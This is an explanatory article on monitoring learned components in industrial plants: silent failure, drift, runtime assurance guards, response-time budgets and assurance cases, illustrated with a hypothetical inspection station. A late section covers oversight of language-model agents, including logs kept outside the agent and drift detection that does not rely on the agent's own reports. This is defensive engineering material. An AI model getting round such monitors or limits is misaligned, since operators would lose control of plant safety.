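# Monitoring AI components in industrial operation and their interaction with people

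## What a deployed AI component is and why it needs its own monitoring

An AI component is the part of a larger system whose behaviour was learned from data, together with the software that supplies its input and passes on its output. AI components are used, for example, in camera systems that look for scratches at the end of a production line, programs that estimate the quality of a chemical batch before the plant has mixed it, and vision systems that find the runway for a landing aircraft. Monitoring such a component means collecting data while it is in service and using them to judge whether it still works as intended and whether someone should intervene. The deployer is the organisation that puts the component to use and is responsible for its operation. The operator is the person who works with it from shift to shift, in a control room or at an inspection bench.

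The trained model is usually a small part of the deployed system. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, traces much of the operational risk to what surrounds the model: the data it depends on, the configuration, the connecting code, and the software and people that act on its predictions.

### An inspection station

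For example, a camera station on a production line might inspect 20,000 parts a day, of which 1%, or 200, are defective. The camera photographs each part, and a model scores how likely it is to have a defect. If the score is low, the part passes. If the score is high, the model rejects the part, and a controller, an ordinary industrial computer with fixed rules, diverts it into a bin. Parts with scores in between are shown on a screen, where an operator decides. When the plant commissioned the station, the model missed 5% of defects, so ten defective parts a day passed as good.

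The station is invented, but its numbers are ordinary. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) lists data from a Bosch production line with about 1.18 million records and a defect share of 0.6%. A model can also keep up with the station, where 20,000 parts in 24 hours means one part every 4.3 seconds. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a real inspection cell at the Silverline factory where the model took a quarter of a second per image, and the result reached the operator's screen about half a second after the camera took the picture.

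Accuracy is a poor measure on such a line, since a model that passed every part would be right 99% of the time. The two errors also have different consequences. A wrongly rejected part is wasted or someone has to re-examine it, while a missed defect leaves the factory because nothing after the station checks the parts that passed.

### What ordinary software monitoring watches

Operators have monitored large computer systems in service for decades, and the practice is mature. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter in Google's handbook on running online services, recommends four basic measurements: how long requests take, how many arrive, how many fail, and how close the machines are to their limits. A plant's IT department would monitor much the same things at the inspection station, along with whether the station is running.

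Suppose that over eight weeks the lamp above the belt ages and dust settles on the lens cover. The photographs lose contrast and the finest cracks fade into the background, so the share of missed defects rises from 5% to 20%.

| Measurement | Week 1 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Time the station is running | 100% | 100% |
| Response time | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Images processed per day | 20,000 | 20,000 |
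| Software error messages | 0 | 0 |
| Processor load | 60% | 60% |
| Defective parts passed as good, per day | 10 | 40 |

A dull photograph has as many pixels as a sharp one and takes as long to process, so only the value in the last row changes. That value is also the only one the software cannot measure by itself.

Software engineers already recognise that a system can report success and still return the wrong content. Google's chapter counts such a response as an error and adds that only end-to-end tests of the whole system can detect it. In most software, an engineer who suspects wrong content can work out what the right content would have been, but this is much harder with a learned component.

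### Where a learned component differs

An engineer can write down the controller's correct behaviour: when a reject signal arrives, the gate opens within a fifth of a second and then closes. A monitor can check that rule on every part. Nobody can write an equally complete rule for telling a crack from a harmless reflection, which is usually why the plant chose a learned component. In most cases, engineers use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the task but can provide examples (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, 2026). Older inspection software compared each product with ideal patterns drawn up by experts. These patterns served as a kind of specification, but the software needed substantial reprogramming whenever the product or its defects changed (Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues, *Trimming the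 Risk*, 2024). A trained model reduces that labour, but it also removes the written pattern that a monitor could have checked the result against. Looking inside the model does not replace that pattern. Dario and colleagues note that a rule about the activity of an artificial neuron gives a safety engineer no useful information.

Wrong outputs also raise no alarm, because "pass" is a valid output whether or not the part has a crack. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, describe this as silent failure: the software keeps running without a crash, and the failure shows up in bad decisions. A neural network returns an answer to any input in the right numerical format, so even a photograph of an empty belt gets a score. Sometimes the model's confidence drops in such cases and they are sent to the operator. But Abbassi and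 colleagues point out that modern networks often give probabilities close to 0 or 1 when they are wrong, and that even a carefully adjusted confidence score can become unreliable once the inputs have changed. When the model is confident in a wrong answer, the case is not sent to the operator's screen at the station.

Monitoring also depends on correct answers, which the field calls labels. The operator provides them for the uncertain cases, and a second inspector could provide them for the reject bin, but no one rechecks the passed parts, which are the great majority. A missed defect comes to light weeks later through a customer's complaint, or never, so the station's daily work doesn't directly measure its miss rate. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists this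 well-known difficulty among the barriers to monitoring. Focus group participants also told Leest and colleagues that, with some systems, acting on a prediction can prevent the outcome that would have tested it. If a bearing is replaced because a model predicted its failure, no one can find out whether it would have failed.

In some plants, each prediction can later be checked against a measured result. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (Gao, Perathoner and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that predicts the quality of a process chemical from measurements of its raw materials. The plant makes three or four batches a week and records the quality of the finished product.

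An AI component depends on sensors and data, so faults outside the model can make it fail. Naveed and colleagues write that a fault in data preparation can pass unnoticed into a model that is working properly. The measured effect of poorer images varies widely. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) reports tests of three visual defect detectors, scored by the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen defective image above a randomly chosen good one, where 50% is equivalent to guessing. Artificial disturbances such as blur, noise, shadows and shifted colours cut the scores from about 91% to 74%, 65% and 49%. When the photographers physically changed the lighting, background or camera angle, the scores fell by only 1.6 to 3.7 percentage points. The experimenters chose how harsh the artificial disturbances were, so the smaller losses are probably a better guide to everyday variation in a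 factory, though they come from a single set of images.

Finally, an AI component can get worse even if nobody has changed it. When ordinary software starts to misbehave, engineers look for a recent change in the code or settings, but in this case there may be none to find. Gao and colleagues studied records of about 1,200 batches from a chemical plant over five years. In that time, a raw-material supplier moved production to another site, equipment wore and raw materials aged. When the researchers replayed the records with a model that they never retrained, many of its errors grew larger than the entire control range, the band within which the plant wants the quality value to stay. Some exceeded twice that range. These results cover one product and one quality measure, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to other plants, but supplier moves and equipment wear are not unusual.

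### What carries over from ordinary practice

Much of conventional software monitoring also works for AI components. A station with a dead camera or a full disk cannot protect anyone, and the usual measurements will catch such faults sooner than any statistical test. It is also established practice to check whether all the expected data fields are present, whether the values are fresh, and whether the format has changed. End-to-end tests carry over as seeded tests, in which a plant puts a part with a known defect on the belt and checks whether it ends up in the reject bin.

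Google's advice on averages applies here almost unchanged. In the chapter's example, a web service with a mean response time of a tenth of a second may still keep 1% of its users waiting for five seconds. If 5% of the parts at the station are a new black variant, and the model misses 60% of the defects on those, the overall miss rate rises only from 5% to just under 8%. Staff could easily mistake that increase for ordinary weekly variation.

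The discipline about alarms also applies to AI components. People who get too many alarms begin to skim and then ignore them, including real ones, so Google's engineers want each urgent alarm to require action. They also tell teams never to alert a person merely because "something seems a bit weird", outside narrow security audits. That advice fits less well when the correct answers needed to check a learned component arrive late, because an odd pattern in the images or scores may be the only warning before complaints come in. Deployers then have to either act on weaker evidence than a software team would accept or act late.

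### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change after deployment in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. To distinguish its forms, let X be the input, here the photograph, and Y the correct answer, defective or sound. P(X) describes how often each kind of photograph occurs. P(Y | X) is the probability that a part is defective given its photograph, and P(Y) is the overall share of defective and sound parts.

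Input drift occurs when P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) gives the example of a factory that inspects magnetic tiles. The sensor degrades, the light changes with the seasons and the material varies from batch to batch, so good tiles gradually look different. A crack still counts as a defect, but the model may do worse because its training data held few pictures like the new ones.

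Drift in the relation between inputs and answers, which most authors call concept drift, is a change in P(Y | X), so the same input now has a different correct answer. *Context-Aware Analytics in MOM Applications* (2014) gives a hypothetical example in which a manufacturer trains a model to predict from the quality of incoming aluminium whether the welded product will be defective, then replaces the welding robot with one that tolerates poorer material. Metal that used to lead to defects no longer does. The same thing happens at the inspection station, with no visible change in the photographs, if a customer tightens the contract and a scratch that was acceptable in May counts as a defect in June.

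A change in the mix of outcomes is a change in P(Y). Say a worn punch further up the line doubles the share of defective parts from 1% to 2%, and the defects look the same as before. The model still catches 95% of them, but it now misses 20 defective parts a day instead of 10. Suppose the model also wrongly rejects 1% of sound parts. Before the punch wore down, 190 of the 388 parts rejected each day were defective, or 49%. Afterwards, 380 of 576 were, or 66%. By that measure the model seems to have improved, although it has not changed. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) concludes that an alarm based on accuracy or the error rate can go off because of a change in the mix alone.

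According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a deployer without the true outcomes can detect input drift from the inputs and can partly detect a change in the mix, but cannot detect concept drift. This is awkward because concept drift is the form in which what the model learned is no longer true.

Real events seldom fit just one type of drift. If defects become more common, photographs of cracks become more common too, so P(X) changes along with P(Y). By Bayes' rule, a faint, ambiguous mark is then also more likely to be a real crack, and a threshold that suited a line with 1% defects may no longer suit it. *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020) noted that the literature defines the types of drift inconsistently, and it still does. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) uses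 "label drift" for a shift in the model's own predictions, where others mean a shift in the true outcomes. When a supplier claims that a product can "detect drift", readers should ask which of these quantities it measures.

Drift does not always do damage, and Leest and colleagues stress that neither the source of a change nor its size shows whether anyone needs to act. A new dye batch in a carpet factory alters every image but may do no harm. The tightened contract makes the model wrong about every borderline scratch, even though the images stay the same. The speed of a change matters too, because a supplier's move shifts the data within days, while a slow change such as wear can stay below an alarm threshold for a long time.

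### Monitors for single inputs and monitors for many

A per-input monitor accepts or rejects each input or output while the system runs. If it rejects one, a fallback takes over, which may be a simpler control, a safe state or a person. At the station, the part goes to the operator whatever its score. Dario and colleagues sort these monitors by what they check. Some check whether conditions lie within the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which the component is meant to work, for instance whether the brightness is within limits and the part number is on the approved list. Others check for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the training data, such as a part with a sticker on it. Still others are meant to predict whether the model will get a given input wrong. This is a separate aim because a model may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail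 on a familiar one.

A population monitor tracks statistics over many inputs, such as the average brightness per hour or the share of parts rejected per shift. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) recommends a simple one, in which someone investigates if the share of carpet that the model flags suddenly changes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) explains that, for robots, more frequent interventions or rising uncertainty can mean that safety margins are shrinking even when no single event counts as a failure.

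Neither monitor can replace the other, because they detect different faults. A per-input check easily detects one black frame from a loose cable, but that frame barely changes an average over 20,000 images. As the lamp ages, each photograph in week 8 may still be within the permitted brightness, so the change shows only in a comparison with week 1. A per-input monitor can also stop the part in front of the camera, whereas a population monitor can only prompt an investigation after many parts have passed.

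Population statistics can mislead, too. Suppose the miss rate rises to 20% over the same weeks that a worn tool pushes the defect share from 1% to 1.2%. The line then produces 240 defective parts a day and the model rejects 192 of them, almost the same as the 190 at commissioning. The chart of rejected parts stays flat while escaped defects rise from 10 to 48 a day.

### What there is to observe

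Both sorts of monitor can observe four things at the station. The first is the inputs, including brightness, focus and the mix of part types. The second is the model's behaviour, meaning its scores, the share of parts it rejects and the share it leaves to the operator. The third is the model's effect on other parts of the system. For example, a burst of false rejects can fill the bin and stop the line even when every device is working. The fourth is what people do with the output, including how long the operator spends on an uncertain case and how often the operator overrides the model by deciding against its recommendation.

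Published schemes divide monitoring into different layers but cover similar things. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2025) is a framework from a Swedish group of companies, agencies and research institutes. Its layers include data, model, infrastructure and application, and it places adoption and override rates in the application layer. Naveed and colleagues use five layers, one of which applies only to AI agents that plan and use tools. In their 94 sources, monitoring concentrates on the model and its predictions, and none of the sources covers the entire system. This gap matters because the things to be monitored affect one another. In the carpet factory, inspectors judge the flagged cases, and their judgments become training data for the next model. If an inspector habitually agrees with the screen, the model's mistakes enter the training data as correct answers,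 and a monitor that covers only the model will show close agreement between the model and the inspector.

NIST's March 2026 report contains the most recent official vocabulary. Rao and colleagues derived its six categories from three workshops and 87 papers, mainly with generative AI in mind, and they acknowledge that the categories overlap. The right-hand column applies them to the inspection station.

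| NIST category | What it measures | At the inspection station |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Missed defects, false rejects, drift |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Uptime, response time, disk space |
| Human factors | Interaction between people and the system, including its transparency and quality | Overrides, time per uncertain case |
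| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Access to the camera feed and the thresholds |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Inspection records that a regulator can demand |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects, for example on human flourishing | Inspectors' jobs and skills across an industry |

The report then catalogues gaps and barriers in each category. The word "operational" can mislead industrial readers. NIST uses it only for the monitoring of infrastructure, whereas in a plant, monitoring a component in operation also includes checking whether its answers are right and what the operators do with them. A supplier could truthfully say that the station has complete operational monitoring in NIST's sense, even if nothing in place would detect a difference between week 1 and week 8.

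## How designers decide what to monitor and what an alarm should trigger

A plant could record hundreds of quantities at the inspection station, but most would not help prevent an accident or a recall. Safety engineers choose what to monitor by working backwards from the harm. Dario and colleagues explain that in conventional safety monitoring, experts first analyse the hazards of the whole system, and the monitor then checks the safety properties derived from that analysis. With an AI component, someone must also translate a property of the system, such as "no cracked part leaves the plant", into something measurable around the model.

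### From a harm to a measurement

One established method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies it to machine learning. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, then the hazards, which are system states that can lead to a loss. They turn each hazard into a constraint that the system must satisfy. In STPA, a controller is anything that enforces a constraint, so the model, the operator and the computer that moves the gate are all controllers. The analysts then ask how each controller could violate the constraint.

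Suppose the parts go into car brakes. The loss is an injury caused when a cracked part breaks, and the hazard is that a cracked part is among those released for shipping. A dirty lens would not be the hazard, because *RL-STPA* (2026), following a 2018 work by Leveson and Thomas, requires a hazard to be a state of the system and not a cause inside one component.

To find the unsafe actions, analysts go through a fixed list, which *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) sets out. A controller can act when it should not, fail to act, act too early or too late, or act for the wrong length of time or with the wrong content. The list helps engineers find accidents in which every component works as designed. Applied to the station, it gives rows like these:

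| Unsafe action | Assumption that should prevent it | What the plant can observe | What the alarm triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model passes a cracked part | The photographs are as clear as at commissioning | Contrast of a printed test pattern beside the belt, in every image | All parts go to manual inspection until someone has cleaned the lens or changed the lamp |
| The operator accepts a cracked part that the model scored as uncertain | The operator has time to examine each image | Length of the queue, seconds per case, seeded defects accepted | The belt slows down or a second inspector joins |
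| The gate computer opens the gate too late and the cracked part travels on | The gate opens within a fifth of a second | A light sensor in the bin that confirms each reject | The belt stops and staff search the parts that followed the last confirmed reject |
| The gate computer lets a part through because no score has arrived | Every part has a score before it reaches the gate | Parts at the gate without a score of their own | The gate diverts the part |

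In the last row, nothing at the station is broken. The gate opens only when it receives a reject signal, so when the model is slow on one image, the part passes by default.

The assumptions behind a design matter most in deciding what to monitor. Leveson (2015) argues in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* that most major accidents follow a gradual increase in risk, as people relax safeguards to meet other goals. The paper's main example is the chemical plant in Bhopal, India. Before the gas release of 1984, the plant stopped refrigerating its methyl isocyanate, and staff raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match, which removed the early warning. An audit two years earlier had noted most of the practices that led directly to the accident, but the company did not ensure that they were corrected. An indicator is therefore of little use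 unless a particular person has the duty and the authority to act on it.

No plant can check every assumption, so designers have to choose what to monitor. The severity of a failure is a safer guide than its estimated likelihood. Leveson distrusts leaving out failures because they seem unlikely. Boeing's engineers had assumed that a dangerous battery failure on the 787 airliner would occur once in ten million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000. Estimates of how often a newly installed model will fail are probably no better.

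In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues propose a way to decide where to place monitors. For each requirement, engineers trace the data paths that could violate it, including paths from one model's output to another's input, and put a monitor only where they have identified a threat. They then test the monitors, which is easier than testing the model because a monitor outputs only yes or no and engineers can feed it deliberately corrupted images. They also store the data from each path so they can later study failures that no monitor caught.

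Some assumptions are hard to write down. Experts can usually give limits for each condition in the operational design domain, but Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, point out that the relations between conditions are much harder to specify in advance. At the station, the lighting and the belt speed may each be within limits while a fast belt in weak light gives blurred pictures. Their method builds the domain from recorded operation. Each recorded condition i gives a new condition x a closeness αᵢ(x) between 0 and 1, and the method combines them:

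α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two recorded conditions have closeness 0.5 and 0.4 to a new condition x and the rest are far away, α(x) is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The new condition is inside the domain if α(x) reaches a set threshold. A plant that uses this formula still has to show that the model performed well under the recorded conditions, because α(x) only measures how close the new condition is to them.

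### A simple guard around a complex component

Engineers cannot verify a large neural network for every input, so they often surround it with components simple enough to verify, an approach called runtime assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. A capable but unverified controller runs the machine, a monitor checks the machine's state, and a simple verified controller takes over when the monitor detects that the state is too close to danger. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup controller performs a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

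*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement as separating capability from authority. The learned controller may propose any action, but its commands reach the machine only while the monitored conditions hold. The guard can take over completely, or it can block or trim a single command and leave the learned controller in charge.

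Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such guards for a pendulum balanced upright and for a small rover. For the pendulum, they estimated the set of states from which a simple backup controller could still restore balance. The monitor has to switch to the backup while the pendulum is still in that set, because the backup probably cannot recover from states outside it. They could not write equations for everything a rover might meet, so they set limits on its speed and its distance to obstacles. In both experiments, the backup prevented failures that the learned component would have caused.

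The safety argument is short. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, write x for the state of the system and S(x) for the set of actions that are safe in that state. They assume a check that never approves an action outside S(x). They also assume that, from every permitted state, the backup has an action in S(x) that leads to another permitted state. If the check approves the model's action, the action is safe. If it does not, the system takes the backup action, which is also safe. The result holds however bad the model is, so everything depends on the assumptions. In a plant, they amount to four conditions:

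- The monitor measures the hazard, or something that reliably changes with it.
- The monitor and the fallback act before the harm is unavoidable.
- The fallback is safe from the state in which it takes over.
- The monitor and the fallback do not fail for the same reason as the AI component.

Zheng and colleagues note that a monitor can detect a violation only if the other components make the relevant state available to it. If a supplier delivers a sealed camera unit that outputs only pass or reject, designers cannot run most of the checks in the table above.

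A monitor has to predict ahead to act in time. In the driving simulations in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), monitors that predicted only one or two steps ahead reacted too late.

Whether a fallback is safe depends on the machine. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that cutting the power to a robot may make it drop its load or fall over. It recommends a series of responses, ordered so that each one still works when the failed components do not. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists some of these responses, such as reducing speed, restricting the workspace and putting down an object, and says that normal work should resume only once the conditions for the task hold again. Proving that a fallback is safe can be difficult even in theory. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) avoids the need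 for such a proof by storing a backup sequence of commands from earlier steps and checking it while the system runs. However, this makes the monitor more complicated, and the monitor must itself be correct.

Two safeguards failing together is the easiest of these problems to overlook. Suppose the model misses ten defective parts a day, and a second check at the station catches 90% of defective parts when engineers test it alone. If the two err independently, the second check catches nine of the ten and one escapes. But the model mostly misses faint cracks, and a check that uses the same photographs will probably miss them too. If it catches only 20% of the parts that the model missed, eight escape. Bansal and colleagues recommend redundancy with different algorithms or sensors, because copies of a learned component tend to share its faults. Separate hardware can also fail together, as it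 did at the Buncefield oil depot in England. Akintoye and Harrow (2016) recount in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* that a level sensor failed, so the operator got no high-level alarm. The independent switch that should then have stopped the inflow also failed, and the tank overflowed and exploded.

### When nothing else can measure the hazard

Simplex suits control problems because the dangerous state is easy to measure. A sensor on the pendulum's axis measures its angle independently of the neural network. In perception, the model has to identify what is in front of the camera, and often no other component can do this. At the station, a simple verified check would need a rule for recognising cracks, and nobody could write one.

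One exception is Perception Simplex, the design that Bansal and colleagues extend, which backs up a car's learned vision with a classical obstacle detector that uses LiDAR, a laser distance sensor. Its designers proved that the detector will always detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height y is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of 0.01 for k and 0.2 metres for b, the guarantee at 30 metres covers obstacles at least half a metre high. The designers use this bound to derive a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. The detector works because detecting that something solid is in the way is much simpler than what the vision model does. It does not identify the obstacle, and its only response is to bring the car to a full stop.

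At the station, a laser gauge could independently confirm that a hole is in the right place. Detecting hairline cracks would require a different physical test, such as an electrical probe. Without one, the plant has only indirect monitors, which can establish that a photograph is sharp or resembles the training data, but not that the part is sound. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, cites the automotive system SMIRK, whose safety case relies on a monitor for out-of-distribution inputs. Such a monitor has no measurement of the road to compare with the model's answer. It may also be a learned component, and Christensen and colleagues object that it then needs its own training data, operating conditions and assurance.

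A verified planner does not correct errors in the vision model that feeds it. Zheng and colleagues observe that if the vision model leaves out a pedestrian, every later step can be formally correct, but only for a scene without the pedestrian.

### The time condition

For a fallback to count as protection, the whole chain has to finish before the harm:

detection + alert + human response + physical action < time to harm

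The process industries have worked with this condition for decades. They call its right-hand side the process safety time and usually measure it from the alarm or trip point. Akintoye and Harrow estimate it by dividing the distance between the alarm point and the danger point by the speed at which the process moves from one to the other. In their example, a compressor's alarm sounds at 80 °C and its limit is 120 °C. If the temperature rose by 10 °C a minute, the process safety time would be four minutes.

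Suppose a learned controller sets the coolant flow of a small reactor, and a wrong setting leads to dangerous pressure 90 seconds later. The monitor needs 4 seconds to detect the error and 1 second to sound the alarm. The operator needs 60 seconds to notice, understand and decide, and the relief valve takes 30 seconds to open fully. The full response takes 95 seconds, which is too long for the operator to be the fallback. If the monitor opens the valve directly, the response takes 35 seconds.

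A small improvement in the operator's response would not make the human fallback adequate. If training cut that response to 50 seconds, the total would be 85 seconds, but valves and sensors slow down as they wear and foul. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, discusses the common rule of thumb that an automatic safety function should respond within half the process safety time. Over ten years, this margin allows for a slowdown of 10% of the original time each year. At that rate, the valve would need 36 seconds after two years, and the total would be 91 seconds, which exceeds the process safety time of 90 seconds. The automatic version meets the rule because it responds in 35 seconds, within the 45-second limit.

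Even 60 seconds is little time for an operator to respond by the standards of the process industries. Akintoye and Harrow cite an industry guideline that recommends allowing at least 20 to 30 minutes for an operator to respond to a safety alarm. They simulated three hazards at a xylene column that their firm was designing and concluded that an alarm could not count as effective protection, because the available time was well below this in each case. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, a trade article, gives 10 to 15 minutes as the usual figure and says that only an automatic function is adequate when about 10 seconds are available. White, in *Can Your Operators Respond Quickly Enough to Safety Alarms?*, writes that a disproportionate share of process safety incidents involved operator actions that went wrong or came too late.

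An alarm needs at least a sensor, an alarm signal, an operator response, and equipment that puts the operator's action into effect, according to *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* from Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). If the plant claims that the alarm reduces a risk by more than a factor of ten, HSE treats the whole chain, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system, which must meet the stricter standard that applies to automatic trips.

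At the inspection station, the operator can serve as the fallback because an uncertain part can wait, but the operator can review only so many parts in a given time. If the model sends 2% of parts to the screen, a new case arrives every 216 seconds. If the lamp ages and the share rises to 20%, one arrives every 22 seconds, and an operator who needs 30 seconds per case falls behind. A monitor on the queue should therefore be able to slow the belt.

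The deployer can sometimes lengthen the time to harm instead of shortening the chain. If the plant runs a seeded test every eight hours and holds all parts in the warehouse until the next test succeeds, it can still recall the whole shift's output from the warehouse after a failed test.

### Checks where components meet

Many failures begin with a change that looks harmless to the people who make it. Zheng and colleagues want each interface to specify each value's units, uncertainty, origin and period of validity, and how a component reports "unknown". Engineers can then check the specification while the system runs.

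| Change | How it does harm | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Stale data | The camera software freezes and resends one sharp image of a sound part | Match the time stamp and part number of each image to the part on the belt |
| Changed units | A replacement sensor sends degrees Fahrenheit where the model expects Celsius | Send the unit with the value and refuse a mismatch |
| Recalibrated sensor | A technician resets the camera's colour balance and every photograph shifts | Record each calibration and run the same reference parts before and after it |
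| Altered downstream threshold | An engineer raises the score at which the gate rejects, to reduce waste | Compare the live value with the approved one every shift, and repeat the seeded test after any change |
| Two adaptive components | Each corrects for the other's corrections | Log both on one clock, then freeze one and see whether the swings stop |
| Model retrained on its own effects | Defects that the model missed return as examples of sound parts | Keep a test set that independent inspectors have labelled and that never enters training |

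Range checks are a poor substitute for the unit check, because a factory could plausibly have both a mild room at 70 °F and a hot tank at 70 °C. The frozen image would also pass any test of sharpness or familiarity, because its only fault is its age.

Two components that are each stable alone can be unstable together. Suppose an automatic lamp and a camera's exposure control both measure the brightness of the final image, and each corrects a share g of the remaining error e at every step. Together they change the error to (1 − 2g) × e. With g = 1, either device alone would remove an error of 10 units in one step, but together they make it alternate between −10 and 10 indefinitely. With g = 0.4, the error shrinks to a fifth at each step. A monitor that checks each image separately might accept all these images, so the plant needs a record of the adjustments over time. Some formal guarantees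 also don't cover loops like this. Bansal and colleagues prove that a safety monitor may use certain outputs of the model, but they assume that information flows only from sensing to control.

Nesti and colleagues warn that a guard can make a machine unstable by switching back and forth between two controllers. One remedy is to hand control back only when the machine's state is well inside the safe region, so that a small fluctuation at the boundary does not cause another switch.

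Retraining creates a slower feedback loop when one model's errors become training labels for the next. In the carpet factory, this can happen because inspectors habitually agree with the screen. A plant can also create the loop without inspectors, by labelling every part the model passes as sound. The next model is then trained to treat the missed defects as acceptable and will probably miss more of them.

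### Language-model assistants and agents

Some plants now use large language models, which generate text, to answer questions about maintenance or summarise a shift. AI agents can also carry out actions through software tools. The most specific official advice for industry is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other government bodies from seven countries. Operational technology is the equipment that controls physical processes. According to the guidance, language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. It places them mainly in business networks, away from the machines, and recommends conventional machine learning for prediction on the plant floor.

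An assistant can do harm even if it controls nothing. For example, a technician might ask for the tightening torque of a flange, and the assistant might accurately quote a manual that the manufacturer has since replaced. A log of only the question and answer would not show that the manual was outdated. CISA asks deployers to log inputs and outputs with time stamps, under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. For an assistant that searches documents, the logged inputs have to include the retrieved passages and their versions. For an agent, the log also needs to include every tool call, with the values sent and the result returned. The plant should collect this log outside the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies the same principle to drift detection, which it says must run independently of the agent and not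 rely on the agent's own reports. It also recommends that developers validate new information before it enters an agent's long-term memory and save earlier states of that memory so that corruption can be undone.

Limits on an AI system's actions follow the logic of Simplex. The safest assistant has no route into the control network, and CISA prefers designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system. If an agent may propose a temperature setting, an ordinary controller can enforce the limits, for example 60 to 80 °C and no more than 2 °C of change in ten minutes. A proposal of 85 °C then has no effect, whatever reasoning produced it. CISA also recommends setting thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI systems, and advises against letting AI actively control the plant without a human in the loop. Having a human in the loop may not be enough, because CISA also warns that problems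 can escalate before operators notice. Requiring a person to approve an action beforehand is an effective barrier if the process can wait, but a person expected to interrupt an action already under way needs enough time to notice the problem and respond.

A deployer may not know when a vendor updates its AI. CISA recommends contracts that require vendors to disclose signs that their AI can give improper advice. Such a clause might not cover a routine update that the vendor considers an improvement, so the contract should also require a version number and advance notice of updates. The plant can also test the assistant every day with a fixed set of questions whose answers are known. Language models' answers usually vary somewhat at random, so one changed answer is weak evidence that the model has changed. If the plant asks 40 questions five times each, and the assistant normally gets about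 190 of the 200 answers right but one morning gets 165, the plant has good reason to withdraw it and call the vendor.

### Keeping the assurance case true

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It is normally a tree, with a main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom. The evidence dates from before deployment, and *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that static arguments can become obsolete as operating conditions change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists model updates, retraining, fresh data and new tools as changes to the system that can also invalidate the old evidence. If a model version does well on seeded tests for a year, the plant cannot simply count those results as evidence for the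 next version.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators to define what to monitor. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that each indicator belongs to one claim in the safety case and compares a measured value with a threshold. If the value crosses the threshold, the claim is false.

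For the station, the main claim might be that no more than ten defective parts escape a day. That number is the daily part count times the defect rate times the share of defects the model misses: 20,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 10. The case therefore needs a claim about each factor, and another that the gate removes every reject. A counter measures the part count, a hand-inspected sample taken before the camera measures the defect rate, seeded tests measure the model's miss rate, and the sensor in the bin checks the gate. If the hand-inspected sample shows 2% defects, the main claim is false even though the model hasn't changed.

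Customer complaints are a lagging indicator because they come after the failure, while the contrast of the test pattern is a leading indicator. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) also recommends indicators for autonomous machinery in open work yards, where nobody can fully predict the surroundings. The indicators could test assumptions about how often certain situations arise.

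Designers should decide in advance what happens when a threshold is crossed. For vehicles, Ratiu and colleagues describe responses ranging from lower speeds to a smaller operating area to grounding the whole fleet, followed by changes to the system or to the safety case. At the station, the equivalent responses are slowing the belt, manually inspecting the affected part type, and stopping.

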